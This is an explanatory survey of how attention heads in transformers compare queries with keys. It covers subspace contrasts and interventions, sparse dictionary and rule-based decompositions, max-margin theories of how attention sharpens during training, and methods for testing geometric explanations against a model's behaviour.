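Two properties that need five dimensions each cannot have separate subspaces in an eight-dimensional head. In such cases the toy model compressed both into the available dimensions, so some directions represented both properties. This is an example of superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. The recovered ranks then no longer matched the true ones.

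As an extreme case, suppose a head has one dimension and each key is twice the colour plus the shape, with both coded as ±1, so the four kinds of item lie at 3, 1, −1 and −3. The contrasts for colour and shape then give the same direction, because there is only one. Swapping two keys along it swaps both properties, so the intervention can't test them separately.

Interference from some overlap between properties does little harm in a head as long as the right key's score stays well ahead of the others. Lee and colleagues suggest that this effect of the softmax allows the compression. A model can therefore select the right items even though the properties have no separate subspaces for an analyst to find.

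With enough room, the model instead split each property the experimenters had defined into several independent components within the head. Each component of the query interacted mainly with its counterpart in the key.

### Categories in a language model

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to two language models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, which have about 8 and 4 billion parameters. They ran the same kinds of intervention on both models, and the results below are for Llama.

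Some heads act as filters. When a prompt lists words and then names a category, these heads attend to the words in that category. To find them, Lee and colleagues wrote 2,000 prompts with at least five items per category and kept the three heads that gave the queried items the most attention relative to the rest. The query came from the last token of the prompt. If the category was fruit, the matching keys came from the fruits in the list and the other keys came from the remaining items.

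The contrasts for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each had rank 1. This result alone doesn't establish that the model stores a category in one dimension, because the set-up makes rank 1 likely. In the contrast for fruits, for example, every query is for fruit, so the queries are probably similar. The contrast is then close to the outer product of two vectors, which always has rank 1. One vector is the average query, and the other is the difference between the average fruit key and the average key of the other items.

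The plots are more informative. Lee and colleagues used PCA to plot the queries and keys in the five-dimensional subspace spanned by the five directions. The first component only separated queries from keys, a gap that could be removed without affecting attention by shifting all the keys by the same vector. In the second and third components, each category's keys formed a cluster that lined up with the queries for the same category. A plot of the keys of 13 categories, including male names, cities and birds, also had clear clusters.

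The intervention used 1,000 new prompts and replaced a queried item's coordinates along the five directions with those of an item from another category. Attention moved from the original category to the new one, for example from a fruit to an animal, and far more than with a random five-dimensional subspace. Some attention did not move, so these heads also use something outside the five directions.

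### Order and identity

The second test concerns binding, the way a model keeps track of which things belong together. A prompt states that the hat is in box O, the jam is in box Z and so on, and then asks which box the jam is in. Earlier work had found that models can answer by order, retrieving the second box because the jam was the second object, or by identity, retrieving the box that goes with "jam". The key is computed at the box label, so in either case earlier layers must already have added information about the object or its order at that position.

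Lee and colleagues used 3,000 prompts with nine objects in nine boxes, and kept the nine heads that attended to the correct box in at least 30% of cases, compared with 11% expected by chance. To test for order, they asked about the same object in every prompt, shuffled the object-box pairs, and contrasted the box in the matching place with the others. To test for identity, they copied each prompt and replaced the queried object in both the statement and the question. For example, if the original put the jam in box Z and asked where the jam was, the copy put the pen in box Z and asked about the pen. They contrasted the jam's box in the original with the pen's box in the copy. Both boxes have the same place in the order, so the contrast isolates the object's identity.

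Order usually had rank 2 or 3. Nine unrelated markers would need at least eight dimensions, so the model must arrange the nine places in a way that takes fewer. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) had already found that order occupies a low-rank subspace of a model's activations and affects which things the model binds together. The contrast locates order in the space where a head compares queries with keys. If neighbouring places lie close together there, as keys on a circle do, a head should confuse neighbouring boxes more often than distant ones.

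Identity usually had rank 9 or 10. The prompts contained nine objects, but the rank isn't simply a count of them, because the ranks levelled off as Lee and colleagues used more objects to build the contrast.

The interventions on 1,000 test prompts swapped coordinates between the key of the correct box and the key of another:

| Coordinates swapped | Attention that moved to the other box |
|---|---|
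| Order only | Some |
| Identity only | Some |
| Both | Most |
| Random subspaces of the same size | Almost none |

We would expect this result from the example with colours and shapes, where two items that swap one property end up with one match each. The order test also used objects that were not in the questions used to build the order contrast, so the order subspace works for other words and does not represent only the one object in those questions.

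The first few principal components of the raw queries and keys also showed the order of the boxes. PCA did not show where identity was represented, and it can't measure how many dimensions a property uses.

### Splitting a score among subspaces

Swapping coordinates tests whether a subspace matters. To measure how much it contributes to a particular score, Lee and colleagues split the query. They project it onto the order subspace, project what remains onto the identity subspace and keep the rest as a third part. The dot product is linear in the query, so the score splits in the same way:

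$$s_{ij} = s_{ij}^{\text{order}} + s_{ij}^{\text{identity}} + s_{ij}^{\text{rest}}$$

In the plotted example, identity contributes more than order, perhaps only because its subspace has more dimensions. The order part gives some of its score to one wrong box, and the identity part gives some to another. These errors can become invisible after the softmax. Part of each score comes from neither property. A single example can't establish how large this unexplained part usually is, but the attention that did not move in the interventions also suggests that it matters.

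Lee and colleagues point out that the split depends on which subspace comes first when the two overlap, because the first gets credit for the shared part. They put order first because it has fewer dimensions. The effect can be large even if the subspaces share no direction, so long as they are not perpendicular. In the earlier example, the query (3, 1) and the key (1, 1) have a dot product of 4, and colour and shape contribute 2 each by construction. Projection gives different answers:

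| Method | Colour | Shape | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| By construction | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Colour first | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Shape first | 1 | 4 | −1 |

Both projections add up to the right total, but neither gives the right shares. Stretching the axes of query-key space would change the shares again, because it changes which directions are perpendicular. The split is useful for noticing that something is missing, but its exact proportions are less reliable.

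### Naming the property in advance

The analyst has to name a property before using a contrast to find it, which Lee and colleagues regard as a limitation. A property that nobody thought of stays in the unexplained part, which can show the analyst that something is missing but not what it is.

A contrast can also work when the analyst has given the direction the wrong name. Suppose a head compares things by whether they are edible. A contrast between fruits and vehicles would still find a direction, and swapping along it would move attention from apples to lorries. The same would happen if the head compared things by whether they are fruits, so an analyst would have to try bread, which is edible but not a fruit, to find out which name is right. Even a correct name may refer to a different unit from the one the model uses, as when the toy model split its properties into components.

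Letting an algorithm choose the properties raises other problems. Lee and colleagues note that the subspaces may differ in size and that several may have the same visible effect, such as attending to the same token, which would make them hard to tell apart. Two groups have tried to learn the parts of attention without choosing the properties beforehand, both in GPT-2 small, an older language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each.

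### Sparse masks

In *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Wynroe and Sharkey (2024) trained two dictionaries for a layer, one for queries and one for keys. Each is a learned list of 2,400 features, of which only 14 to 20 are active at a time. The dictionaries use the active features to produce queries and keys for every head in the layer.

The training aimed mainly to reproduce the attention pattern, rather than the original queries and keys, because most differences between low scores vanish in the softmax. In an early trial, Wynroe and Sharkey trained dictionaries to reproduce the queries and keys themselves, and needed about 16,000 features to get comparably good patterns. Much of the variation in queries and keys therefore seems to have no effect on attention.

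The dictionaries alone don't specify which query features go with which key features. If $f_m$ and $g_n$ are the strengths of query feature $m$ and key feature $n$, the score is, apart from a bias and a constant,

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} f_m(x_i)\, M_{mn}\, g_n(x_j)$$

where $M_{mn}$ is what that pair of features contributes to a given head. The largest entries of $M$ are not necessarily the important ones. Two features may never occur in the same text, for example, or may affect only scores that are too low to matter. So the second stage of training multiplies every entry by an adjustable number, the mask, and penalises each number that isn't zero. An entry survives only if the attention pattern gets worse without it.

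Wynroe and Sharkey did this for three of the model's layers. Each layer starts with about 69 million entries across its 12 heads, and the mask removed more than 99.9% of them, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000. Most of the removed entries involved dead features, so removing them had no effect. Between 80% and 95% of the features in the dictionaries had died during training, which means they were never active. If 120 to 480 features per dictionary remained alive, they account for between 170,000 and 2.8 million entries, of which the mask kept roughly 1% to 30%.

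The reconstructed patterns preserved almost all of the model's performance, but removing the patterns altogether did less damage than removing other parts of the model, so this test is fairly lenient. A check against known results is more persuasive. Earlier research had identified one head in layer 10 that copies names and another that suppresses copying. For both heads, the strongest pair of features linked a query feature to a key feature that responds to names.

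A second query feature, active on titles that a name should follow, favoured the same key feature. In geometric terms, two groups of queries select the same group of keys for different reasons. A heatmap wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because it would show attention to a name in both. An analyst who contrasted names with other words might also miss the distinction.

Other pairs also made sense, such as a query feature for months with a key feature for numbers that could be the day. But Wynroe and Sharkey described many features and pairs as "extremely opaque". Many were also active on a large share of tokens, whereas this kind of analysis relies on features being rare. One of the most frequently active query features raised attention to the start-of-text marker. That marker is an attention sink, a token that receives much attention although its content is not needed, and attending to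 it is a way for a head to do nothing.

The method also scales poorly. Before any pairs of features are removed, the mask must hold one number for every pair in every head, so doubling the size of both dictionaries quadruples the number of values in the mask.

### Extracting rules

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to explain, in statements a person can read, when each feature of an attention head's output becomes active. They found features using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. One set of autoencoders supplied features of a layer's input, and another, trained on the output of each head, supplied the output features.

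The simplest explanation is a skip-gram rule, which pairs an earlier token with the current one. For example, one output feature in the first layer becomes active at "then" if "If" came earlier. Such a rule requires both a positive score between the query feature and the key feature and a key feature whose value promotes the output feature. The rule therefore describes both where the head attends and what it copies.

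For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 key features whose values promote it most, and for each of those key features, the 100 query features with the highest scores. They ranked these 10,000 pairs by the size of the numbers or by their effect on a small sample of text. The top pairs describe the output feature, and any one of them is enough to predict that the feature will be active.

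Around 100 rules described a majority of the features well. The fit was worse in later layers, which also needed more rules. The test compared each feature's 100 strongest examples with 100 in which it was completely inactive, so it left out the weak and middling cases, which are probably the hardest to predict. The descriptions are also long, though far smaller than a table of every pair of tokens. A head with 100 output features could need up to 10,000 rules, and the masks of Wynroe and Sharkey leave tens of thousands of entries per layer.

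Skip-gram rules also ignore competition between keys. One feature responds to "com" at the end of a web address, after "://". If "twitter" appears in the text, it acts as a distractor: its key draws attention away from "://", and its value suppresses the feature. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule, because the feature is active only if the distractor is absent. To test such rules in the first layer, they added one to four copies of a distractor to the start of a text, and the feature weakened with each copy.

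Reported figures for how often a feature has a distractor range from over a quarter to a majority. In ordinary text, between 5% and 25% of the examples that fit a skip-gram rule also contained the distractor. An analyst who looks only at a feature's strongest examples is unlikely to notice a distractor, because it keeps a text from being a strong example. In a plot of queries and keys, the distractor would be a key that lies further along the query's direction than the expected key.

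A few features follow counting rules. One in the first layer tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. For this feature, the head spreads its attention over many keys, so no single pair of tokens explains its activity.

Friedman and colleagues treat each token as if one feature decided its score, although the score is a sum over many pairs of features. One pair might match a "then" to an "If", while another cancels the match because the "If" is too far back. They also assume that the features that attract attention are the ones whose values matter. This assumption fails if a head attends to a token because of its position but copies its meaning.

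The learned parts still have to be named. In the first layer, each input feature corresponds to a token or a position, so the rules can be read directly. In later layers, someone has to work out what a feature means from the texts that activate it. Wynroe and Sharkey warn that this is error-prone, especially for pairs of features. An analyst could use a learned pair to suggest a property, then compare prompts that differ only in that property.

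## How the arrangement forms during training

The plots so far show models at the end of training. Training programs usually save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints, and an analyst can draw the same plot for each one.

Plotting the queries and keys at several points in training helps to separate what training built from what was already in the random starting weights. It can also show whether a group of queries or keys appeared before, during or after a change in the model's behaviour. For example, Mahajne and Moldwin saved 200 checkpoints of the "+" model. In these, "+" separates from the numbers first, and the split between even and odd numbers settles by step 5,000 to 10,000, about when the rule error fell.

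Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, found that attention heads formed even closer in time to a drop in the loss. They gave small transformers a list of random vectors, the last of which resembled an earlier one, and trained them to output the vector right after that earlier one. The models solved this with two heads in different layers. The first attends from each position to the one before it, which lets the second find the matching vector and attend to the vector after it. For a while the loss hardly moved and neither head had formed. Then both formed just as the loss dropped. A plot of the finished model would show the two heads, but not that the loss had hardly moved before they formed.

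*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracked the weights of a 12-layer model during training and found that the attention matrices had nearly the same statistics in every layer early on. The matrices later grew, and the query and key matrices in the later layers grew the most. Larger query and key matrices tend to sharpen attention, and there is a theory of why training keeps enlarging them.

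### The separation problem

*Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies a model even simpler than the "+" model. It has one trainable query $p$, like the query of the special token many classifiers add to an input to collect information for the answer. The keys are fixed, and each token's value is a single fixed number. The output is the attention-weighted average of these values. Each input is labelled +1 or −1, and the loss falls as the output increases for inputs labelled +1 or decreases for inputs labelled −1.

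Each token's payoff is its value times the label. The loss is lowest when all the attention goes to the token with the highest payoff, but softmax gives every key some weight when the query has finite length. Once the token with the highest payoff also has the highest attention score in every input, lengthening an already long enough query always lowers the loss, so no finite query is optimal. Training therefore keeps lengthening the query, while its direction can converge.

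The direction it tends towards is the solution of

$$\min_p \lVert p \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad p \cdot (k_{\text{best}} - k_t) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every other key } k_t \text{ in every input}$$

This is the shortest query that gives the best key a score gap of at least 1 in every input. (The model does not divide scores by $\sqrt{d}$.) Among all queries of the same length, it has the largest minimum gap. This minimum gap is called the margin, so the query points in the max-margin direction. Support vector machines, an older method for separating two groups of points, solve the same kind of problem.

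Under softmax, a rival's attention weight shrinks exponentially as its gap grows, so when the query vector is long, almost all the misplaced attention goes to the rivals with the smallest gaps. Those rivals cause most of the remaining loss, and further training mostly widens their gaps.

### Three keys in a plane

Tarzanagh and colleagues illustrate this with a single input that has three keys. The best key is at (−0.1, 1) and its rivals are at (0, 0) and (1, 0). The table lists the gaps for some queries of length 1.

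| Query | Gap over (0, 0) | Gap over (1, 0) | Smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.64 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (−0.10, 0.995) | 1.005 | 1.10 | 1.005 |
| (−0.71, 0.71) | 0.78 | 1.48 | 0.78 |

The first query selects the wrong key. The third points in the max-margin direction, which runs from (0, 0) through the best key. Only the rival key at (0, 0) determines this direction, so moving the key at (1, 0) slightly would not change it. In the experiment, gradient descent from several starting points turned towards this direction.

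With a query of length 1 in this direction, the best key gets 59% of the attention. Its share rises to 80% at length 2, 97% at length 4 and 99.95% at length 8. At length 8, the key at (0, 0) gets 2.2 times as much attention as the one at (1, 0), and at length 40 it would get about 53 times as much.

Attention sharpens more slowly as it improves, because there is less left to gain. Gonon and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of their matching task, under certain conditions, the size of the query-key matrix grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Ignoring constants, their formula gives a smallest gap of about 4.6 after 10,000 steps and 6.9 after a million. A hundred times more training therefore reduces a rival's weight, relative to the winner's, from about 1% to 0.1%.

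Tarzanagh and colleagues also trained a vision transformer for 400 epochs on small photographs. The attention of its classification token narrowed to fewer parts of the image as the query-key matrix of the last layer grew. This fits the theory's prediction that attention sharpens, but the measurement, an average over all 12 heads, doesn't show whether the weights had approached a max-margin direction.

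### Which assumptions small models break

The guarantee for gradient descent is narrower than the example suggests. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that it reaches the max-margin direction from any starting point only when there is a single training input and all its tokens except the best one have the same payoff. With more inputs and the same condition on payoffs, they prove only that the query grows without limit. Their general result is for an idealised procedure that finds the best query within a length limit and then raises the limit.

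When payoffs differ, gradient descent can settle on the wrong key. Suppose that, of the three keys above, (1, 0) has the second-highest payoff and (0, 0) the lowest. A query along (1, 0) selects the second-best key, whose score exceeds that of (0, 0) by 1 per unit of query length and that of the best key by 1.1. If the query is long, most of the attention that isn't on the selected key is on (0, 0). Because (0, 0) has a lower payoff, training lengthens the query further in the same direction. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that a query that starts long enough and close enough to such a direction stays close to it. A plot can therefore show clean separation even when the head hasn't found the best token.

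A head in a real transformer has many queries. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up, gives each input its own query and trains the query-key matrix. The separation problem keeps its form, but the measure of matrix size that training minimises depends on how the model stores the matrix. If training adjusts the matrix directly, it minimises the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. If training separately adjusts the query and key weights whose product forms the matrix, as in real models, it minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values.

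Minimising the Frobenius norm and minimising the nuclear norm can lead to different solutions. Suppose that a matrix with singular values 3 and 0 and another with 2 and 2 both achieve the required gaps. The first has the smaller nuclear norm (3 against 4), but the second has the smaller Frobenius norm (2.83 against 3). Training the query and key weights separately favours a small nuclear norm, and therefore heads that compare tokens along few directions. This would help anyone who plots a head on two or three axes. The proof covers only the idealised procedure, although gradient descent showed the same tendency in the paper's experiments.

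The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects which query-key matrix a head learns. *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a one-layer model with one head, the common optimizer Adam approaches the margin for the Frobenius norm, while a newer one, Muon, approaches the margin for the largest singular value alone. In the paper's experiments, both optimizers started from the same weights and data, and after 20,000 steps each was closer to its own predicted solution. So two heads can learn to select the same tokens on the training data and still have different query-key matrices.

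The proof assumes a simplified setting in which all token embeddings are perpendicular to each other, every context contains the token that determines the answer, and no other token occurs in it more often. It also assumes that training runs in two stages. The first fixes what each token predicts, and the second trains attention.

The "+" model breaks most of these conditions. It has 12 tokens in two dimensions, so their embeddings cannot all be perpendicular to each other. It learns its embeddings, queries, keys and values together, so the keys and payoffs change while the queries are learning to select among the keys. The older even number in a context can also be more frequent than the latest one. For a query at a number, there is no best token because the next token is random, so the theory can apply only to the "+" queries.

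Another difference is the feed-forward network after the head. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* shows that when this network is non-linear, the best output may be a mixture of several tokens. It proposes that the weights then have two parts. One grows without limit and excludes the unwanted tokens, and the other stays finite and sets the proportions of the rest. The heads of Pythia-70M are closer to this case, since they often spread their attention over several keys.

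Many models also use weight decay, which stops the growth once the penalty on large weights exceeds the gain from sharper attention. Without it, the growth still stops when training ends. Even in the simplified matching task, the direction of the weights did not always reach the max-margin solution. In some settings the cosine similarity between the weights and that solution stayed between 0.8 and 0.95, and Gonon and colleagues could not tell whether those runs were converging slowly or had settled on another direction.

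### Measuring how queries and keys spread

For models with several layers and many heads, researchers have mostly measured what changes during training rather than deriving it. In *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry*, Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) asked whether queries and keys come to occupy more dimensions or fewer. They trained 36 character-level models of roughly 4 to 8 million parameters on Wikipedia text, one for each combination of three depths, three ways of setting the initial query and key weights, and four random seeds.

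They measured spread with the participation ratio. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances of a set of points along their principal axes, then

$$\text{PR} = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots}$$

Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, and a single non-zero variance gives 1. Variances of 6, 2, 1 and 1 give 100/42, or about 2.4, because most of the spread lies along the first axis. Gupta and colleagues computed the ratio for a whole layer, with the vectors of its four heads joined end to end, so it does not measure how many dimensions any one head uses.

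Averaging over the seeds left 54 trajectories, one for each layer at each depth and starting scheme. Over 45 passes through the data, the participation ratio of the queries rose in 49 trajectories and that of the keys fell in 50. The query ratio minus the key ratio rose in all 54. The queries' average trend was about three times as steep as the keys', so most of this increase came from the queries.

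A change of basis inside a head can alter these numbers without affecting attention. For keys with variance 1 along each of two axes, the earlier stretch diag(10, 0.1) lowers the participation ratio from 2 to 1.0. A fall in the keys' ratio therefore doesn't by itself show that the model's behavior has changed.

Gupta and colleagues also measured two quantities that a change of basis cannot affect. One is the effective rank of the table of scores, which estimates how many dimensions the scores use. The other is the entropy of the attention weights, which is lower when attention is sharper. In the models whose queries and keys started out unrelated, the rank of the scores fell more in layers whose keys contracted more (correlation 0.84). Entropy fell more where rank fell more (correlation 0.77).

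### Changing the keys during training

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the keys' spread causes the sharpening by intervening in the training of the eight-layer model. They used five seeds and 15 passes through the data for each condition.

| Condition | Attention entropy | Standard deviation of scores | Effective rank of scores | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2.19 | 4.43 | 9.7 | 1.207 |
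| Keys forced to contract | 2.08 | 5.41 | 6.0 | 1.227 |
| Spread of key weights held at its initial level | 2.29 | 3.59 | 11.1 | 1.216 |
| Key weights frozen | 2.60 | 3.21 | 10.8 | 1.217 |
| Query weights frozen | 2.55 | 3.59 | 9.4 | 1.220 |

If the entropies use natural logarithms, an entropy of 2.19 corresponds to attention spread evenly over about 9 keys, 2.08 to 8 keys, and 2.60 to 13 or 14. In every seed, forced contraction sharpened attention and frozen key weights softened it. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the keys controls how sharp attention is.

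The table supports a weaker conclusion. Freezing the queries softened attention almost as much as freezing the keys, and either change removes half of what the head can learn about its scores. A more specific test fixed only the spread of the key weights and left them free to rotate. This raised the entropy by 0.10, compared with 0.41 when the keys were frozen entirely, so most of the effect of freezing must come from something other than the spread.

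Forced contraction shrank all but the 32 largest singular values of the key matrix to a twentieth of their size every 100 steps, then rescaled the matrix. If the rescaling restores the matrix's overall size, it enlarges the 32 values that were not shrunk. The scores did become more spread out, and larger differences between scores sharpen attention whatever the number of dimensions. The experiment therefore cannot show whether attention sharpened because the keys had fewer effective dimensions or because the score differences grew. The sharper attention came with the highest loss in the table, so it did not help the model predict text.

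In another condition, the model began with identical query and key weights, and the experimenters rotated the key weights once, early in training. The entropy was 1.74, the lowest of any condition, but the effective rank of the scores was 9.9, slightly higher than without intervention. The different starting weights make a direct comparison unreliable, but attention can evidently become sharp without the scores occupying fewer dimensions.

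### Traces of the starting point

The three starting schemes made the query and key weights identical, independent, or dependent on separate halves of the residual stream. The final losses were 1.191, 1.197 and 1.197, respectively, with no clear statistical difference. A cosine-based measure of alignment between the query and key weights started at 1 in the identical scheme and near 0 in the others. It ended at 0.45 in the identical scheme, 0.19 in the independent scheme and 0.20 in the separate-halves scheme.

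When a head's query and key weights start out identical, each token's key equals its query, so the head initially favours tokens that resemble the query token. Training weakened this tendency without removing it. Deeper models kept more of the difference between initialization schemes, with a gap in alignment between the identical scheme and the closest alternative of 0.14 with four layers and 0.31 with eight.

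In these models, much of the alignment between queries and keys came from the initial weights. A single plot of the finished model would not show this, so an analyst might conclude that the task calls for matching like with like. Checkpoints from training would reveal the role of the initial weights, as would another model trained from a different initialization scheme.

### Whether the trend holds in public models

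Gupta and colleagues repeated the measurements on public checkpoints of GPT-2 small, three Pythia models and two SmolLM2 models, with up to 410 million parameters. The queries' participation ratio rose relative to the keys' in only one of the six, Pythia-70M. Across all six models, it rose in 17 of 116 layers.

In GPT-2 small, which had the most closely spaced checkpoints, the difference between queries and keys increased sharply in the first few percent of training, then shrank as the keys spread out again. The small models may have shown only the increase because their training was short. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether longer training would reverse the trend in the small models too.

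The results gave more support to the link from the spread of the keys to the rank of the scores, and from that rank to entropy. Both correlations were positive in GPT-2 small and all three Pythia models, but neither SmolLM2 model showed both. The four positive results are still modest evidence because they compare checkpoints of the same run, and quantities that all drift in one direction during training will correlate whether or not one affects another.

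The trend held in all 54 trajectories but failed in five of six other models. It was robust to the changes in depth, seed and starting weights across the 36 runs. Those runs all used the same text, split into characters, and the same width and length of training, whereas the public models differed in all of these at once. Repeating a run with more seeds does not show whether a trend holds under other conditions. It is better to treat a trend found in small models as a prediction about a particular kind of model and phase of training, and to look for it in larger models before calling it a law.

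### Tokens that draw together with depth

Some research on transformers uses "clustering" for something else. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics*, study what happens to whole token vectors as they pass through more and more layers of a model whose weights no longer change. Time in their equations stands for depth, and training plays no part:

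$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j A_{ij}\, V x_j$$

Each token moves continuously in the direction of the values it attends to. The model has one head, with the same query, key and value matrices at every depth, and no causal mask, feed-forward network or normalisation. Since the token vectors can grow without limit, Geshkovski and colleagues describe their positions after dividing out the growth that the value matrix $V$ alone would cause.

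The simplest case has one dimension, with all three weights equal to 1. A token at $x$ then gives a token at $y$ the score $xy$. Tokens right of zero attend most to the rightmost token, and tokens left of zero to the leftmost. Attention pulls them outwards, which enlarges the scores and sharpens attention further. In the limit, every token except at most one gives all its attention to one of the two end tokens.

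In more dimensions, the theorem closest to this case assumes that $V$ is the identity and that the query-key matrix is positive definite, so every token has a positive score with itself. Each rescaled token then approaches either zero or the boundary of a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. In simulations, the tokens nearly always gathered at the polytope's corners, and there were usually far fewer corners than tokens. A second theorem allows a more general $V$. If the largest eigenvalue of $V$ is positive and not repeated, and the query-key matrix gives positive scores along the corresponding eigenvector, the tokens approach at most three parallel hyperplanes.

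These clusters consist of vectors in the residual stream, whereas a group in a plot of query-key space consists of one head's queries or keys, often gathered from many texts. Two tokens can be far apart in the residual stream and still have nearly the same key if the head's key projection discards the directions in which they differ.

The theorems also start from given query and key matrices, so they don't explain why training produced those matrices or which property of a token they respond to. The polytope's position depends on the input, and Geshkovski and colleagues know of no general way to predict it without running the whole process. In the "+" model, a token passes through attention only once, so tokens can't gradually move together over successive layers. Training placed the model's even-number keys in the direction of the "+" queries.

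## Testing a geometric explanation

Checkpoints can show when a group of keys formed, but an analyst needs other evidence to confirm what the group does. The easiest test of an explanation is whether it predicts attention on new inputs. The hardest is whether it can be used to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved performance bounds for 151 small transformers, each trained from a different random initialization. Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one layer, with a single 32-dimensional attention head and no feed-forward network. The models' average accuracy over all possible inputs is 99.92%.

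### The size direction

The model gives its answer at the last position, so only that position's query matters. Gross and colleagues computed the singular value decomposition of the full table of token scores. The table has only 64 × 64 entries here, one for each pair of a last number and a number it can attend to. The largest singular value was about 7,800 and the next about 13, so the table is almost exactly one column of numbers times one row.

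The column belongs to the queries, and its 64 entries are nearly equal. The last number in the sequence therefore hardly affects where the head attends. The row belongs to the keys, and its entries increase with the number. Gross and colleagues call it the size direction. If $n_j$ is the number at position $j$, its score is roughly

$$s_j \approx 1.24\, n_j + \text{constant}$$

The whole explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, since $e^{1.24}$ is about 3.4. The value side fails to copy numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of such small numbers.

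### Predicting attention on new inputs

The formula gives specific attention weights for any sequence. For 12 40 37 5, it predicts 98% for the 40 and 2% for the 37. For 40 39 39 39, it predicts only 53% for the 40, because the three 39s are close enough in value to share the rest. The vaguer explanation that the head attends to the largest number fits both results but could not have predicted the difference between them.

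If predictions like these are correct, the explanation applies beyond the examples it came from. It may still be wrong, because a wrong explanation can predict well on ordinary inputs. In the "+" task, for example, the explanation "the head attends to the previous token" would predict the right key in most cases. The analyst should therefore choose inputs for which rival explanations make different predictions, such as an even number followed by several odd ones. The natural explanation of the years head in Claude Haiku 3.5 failed a test of this kind.

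### Rebuilding the scores

An explanation based on the wrong property can also predict attention correctly if that property usually occurs together with the one the head uses. To check this, the analyst computes the scores from the named directions alone. In the largest-number models, that means keeping only the size direction. If the second component of the table is spread evenly over the 64 numbers, dropping it changes a score by about 0.04, while one step in size changes it by 1.24. The part of the scores that depends on position is also small, about 0.3 on average.

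The named directions are enough to produce the attention pattern if scores reconstructed from them closely match the true differences between keys for each query. Suppose one query gives two keys scores of 100 and 101, and another gives them 0 and 1. A reconstruction with scores of 100 and 100 for the first query and 0 and 0 for the second accounts for over 99.9% of the variation. But it predicts equal attention to both keys for each query, while the true weights are 27% and 73%. A reconstruction fails the test whenever the part it leaves out changes which key gets more attention or by how much, even if that part is a tiny share of the total variation.

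### Moving a key

So far the analyst has only observed the model. A stronger test is to change a key and check whether attention changes as the explanation predicts. Suppose the analyst takes the sequence 20 40 3 8 and moves the key of the 20 by 25 steps along the size direction, to where the key of a 45 would be. The explanation predicts that the 20 will now get 99.8% of the attention. Since the 20's value vector hasn't changed, the model should answer 20, not 45.

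The subspace swaps of Lee and colleagues are tests of this kind. They used random subspaces as controls. Such controls matter because a large enough change in any direction may disturb attention. If a random change moves attention just as much as a change along the named direction, that direction isn't special. If the change along the named direction moves attention only part of the way, the explanation is incomplete. Moving a key far beyond the range of real keys can also produce behaviour that never occurs in normal use.

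Passing shows that the direction controls attention in this head. It doesn't show that the attention matters to the model's answer.

### Short value vectors

What a position adds to the head's output is its value vector, after the output matrix, multiplied by its attention weight. The size of this contribution is

$$A_{ij}\, \lVert W_O v_j \rVert$$

Suppose one token gets 80% of the attention and its transformed value has length 0.5, while another gets 20% and its transformed value has length 4. Their contributions have lengths 0.4 and 0.8, so the second token's contribution is twice as long even though that token gets a quarter as much attention.

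Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured these lengths in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. In the head where they varied most, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so the same attention weight could add 13 times as much for one token as for another. Across all heads, the standard deviation averaged 22% of the mean.

The difference was greatest for the marker that BERT uses to separate two paragraphs. This marker gets a lot of attention but contributes little, because its value vector is short where its attention weight is high (rank correlation −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens). Kobayashi and colleagues take this as support for the idea that heads attend to the marker when there is nothing useful to collect. Common words also had shorter value vectors than rare ones, although a word's frequency was hardly related to its attention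 weight.

A correct account of why a head attends to the separator therefore explains very little of what the head adds to the residual stream. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) corrects for this by multiplying each column of the attention pattern by the length of the corresponding transformed value. The correction is easy to make, but a long contribution can still have little effect, because two long contributions that point in opposite directions cancel, and later layers may not use a contribution at all.

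### Replacing the head

To test whether the explanation accounts for the model's answers, the analyst replaces the head's attention weights with the predicted ones and measures accuracy, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. For the largest-number models, each predicted weight would be proportional to $3.4^{n_j}$. Gross and colleagues carried out part of this test by removing the position-dependent part of the scores. Average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, so the models' accuracy doesn't depend on that part.

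If accuracy stays about the same, whatever the explanation leaves out makes little difference on the inputs tested. A clear drop means the explanation leaves out something the model uses. Small drops are harder to judge without a baseline, such as the accuracy when every token gets equal attention. If equal attention works nearly as well as the model's own, almost any explanation will pass the test.

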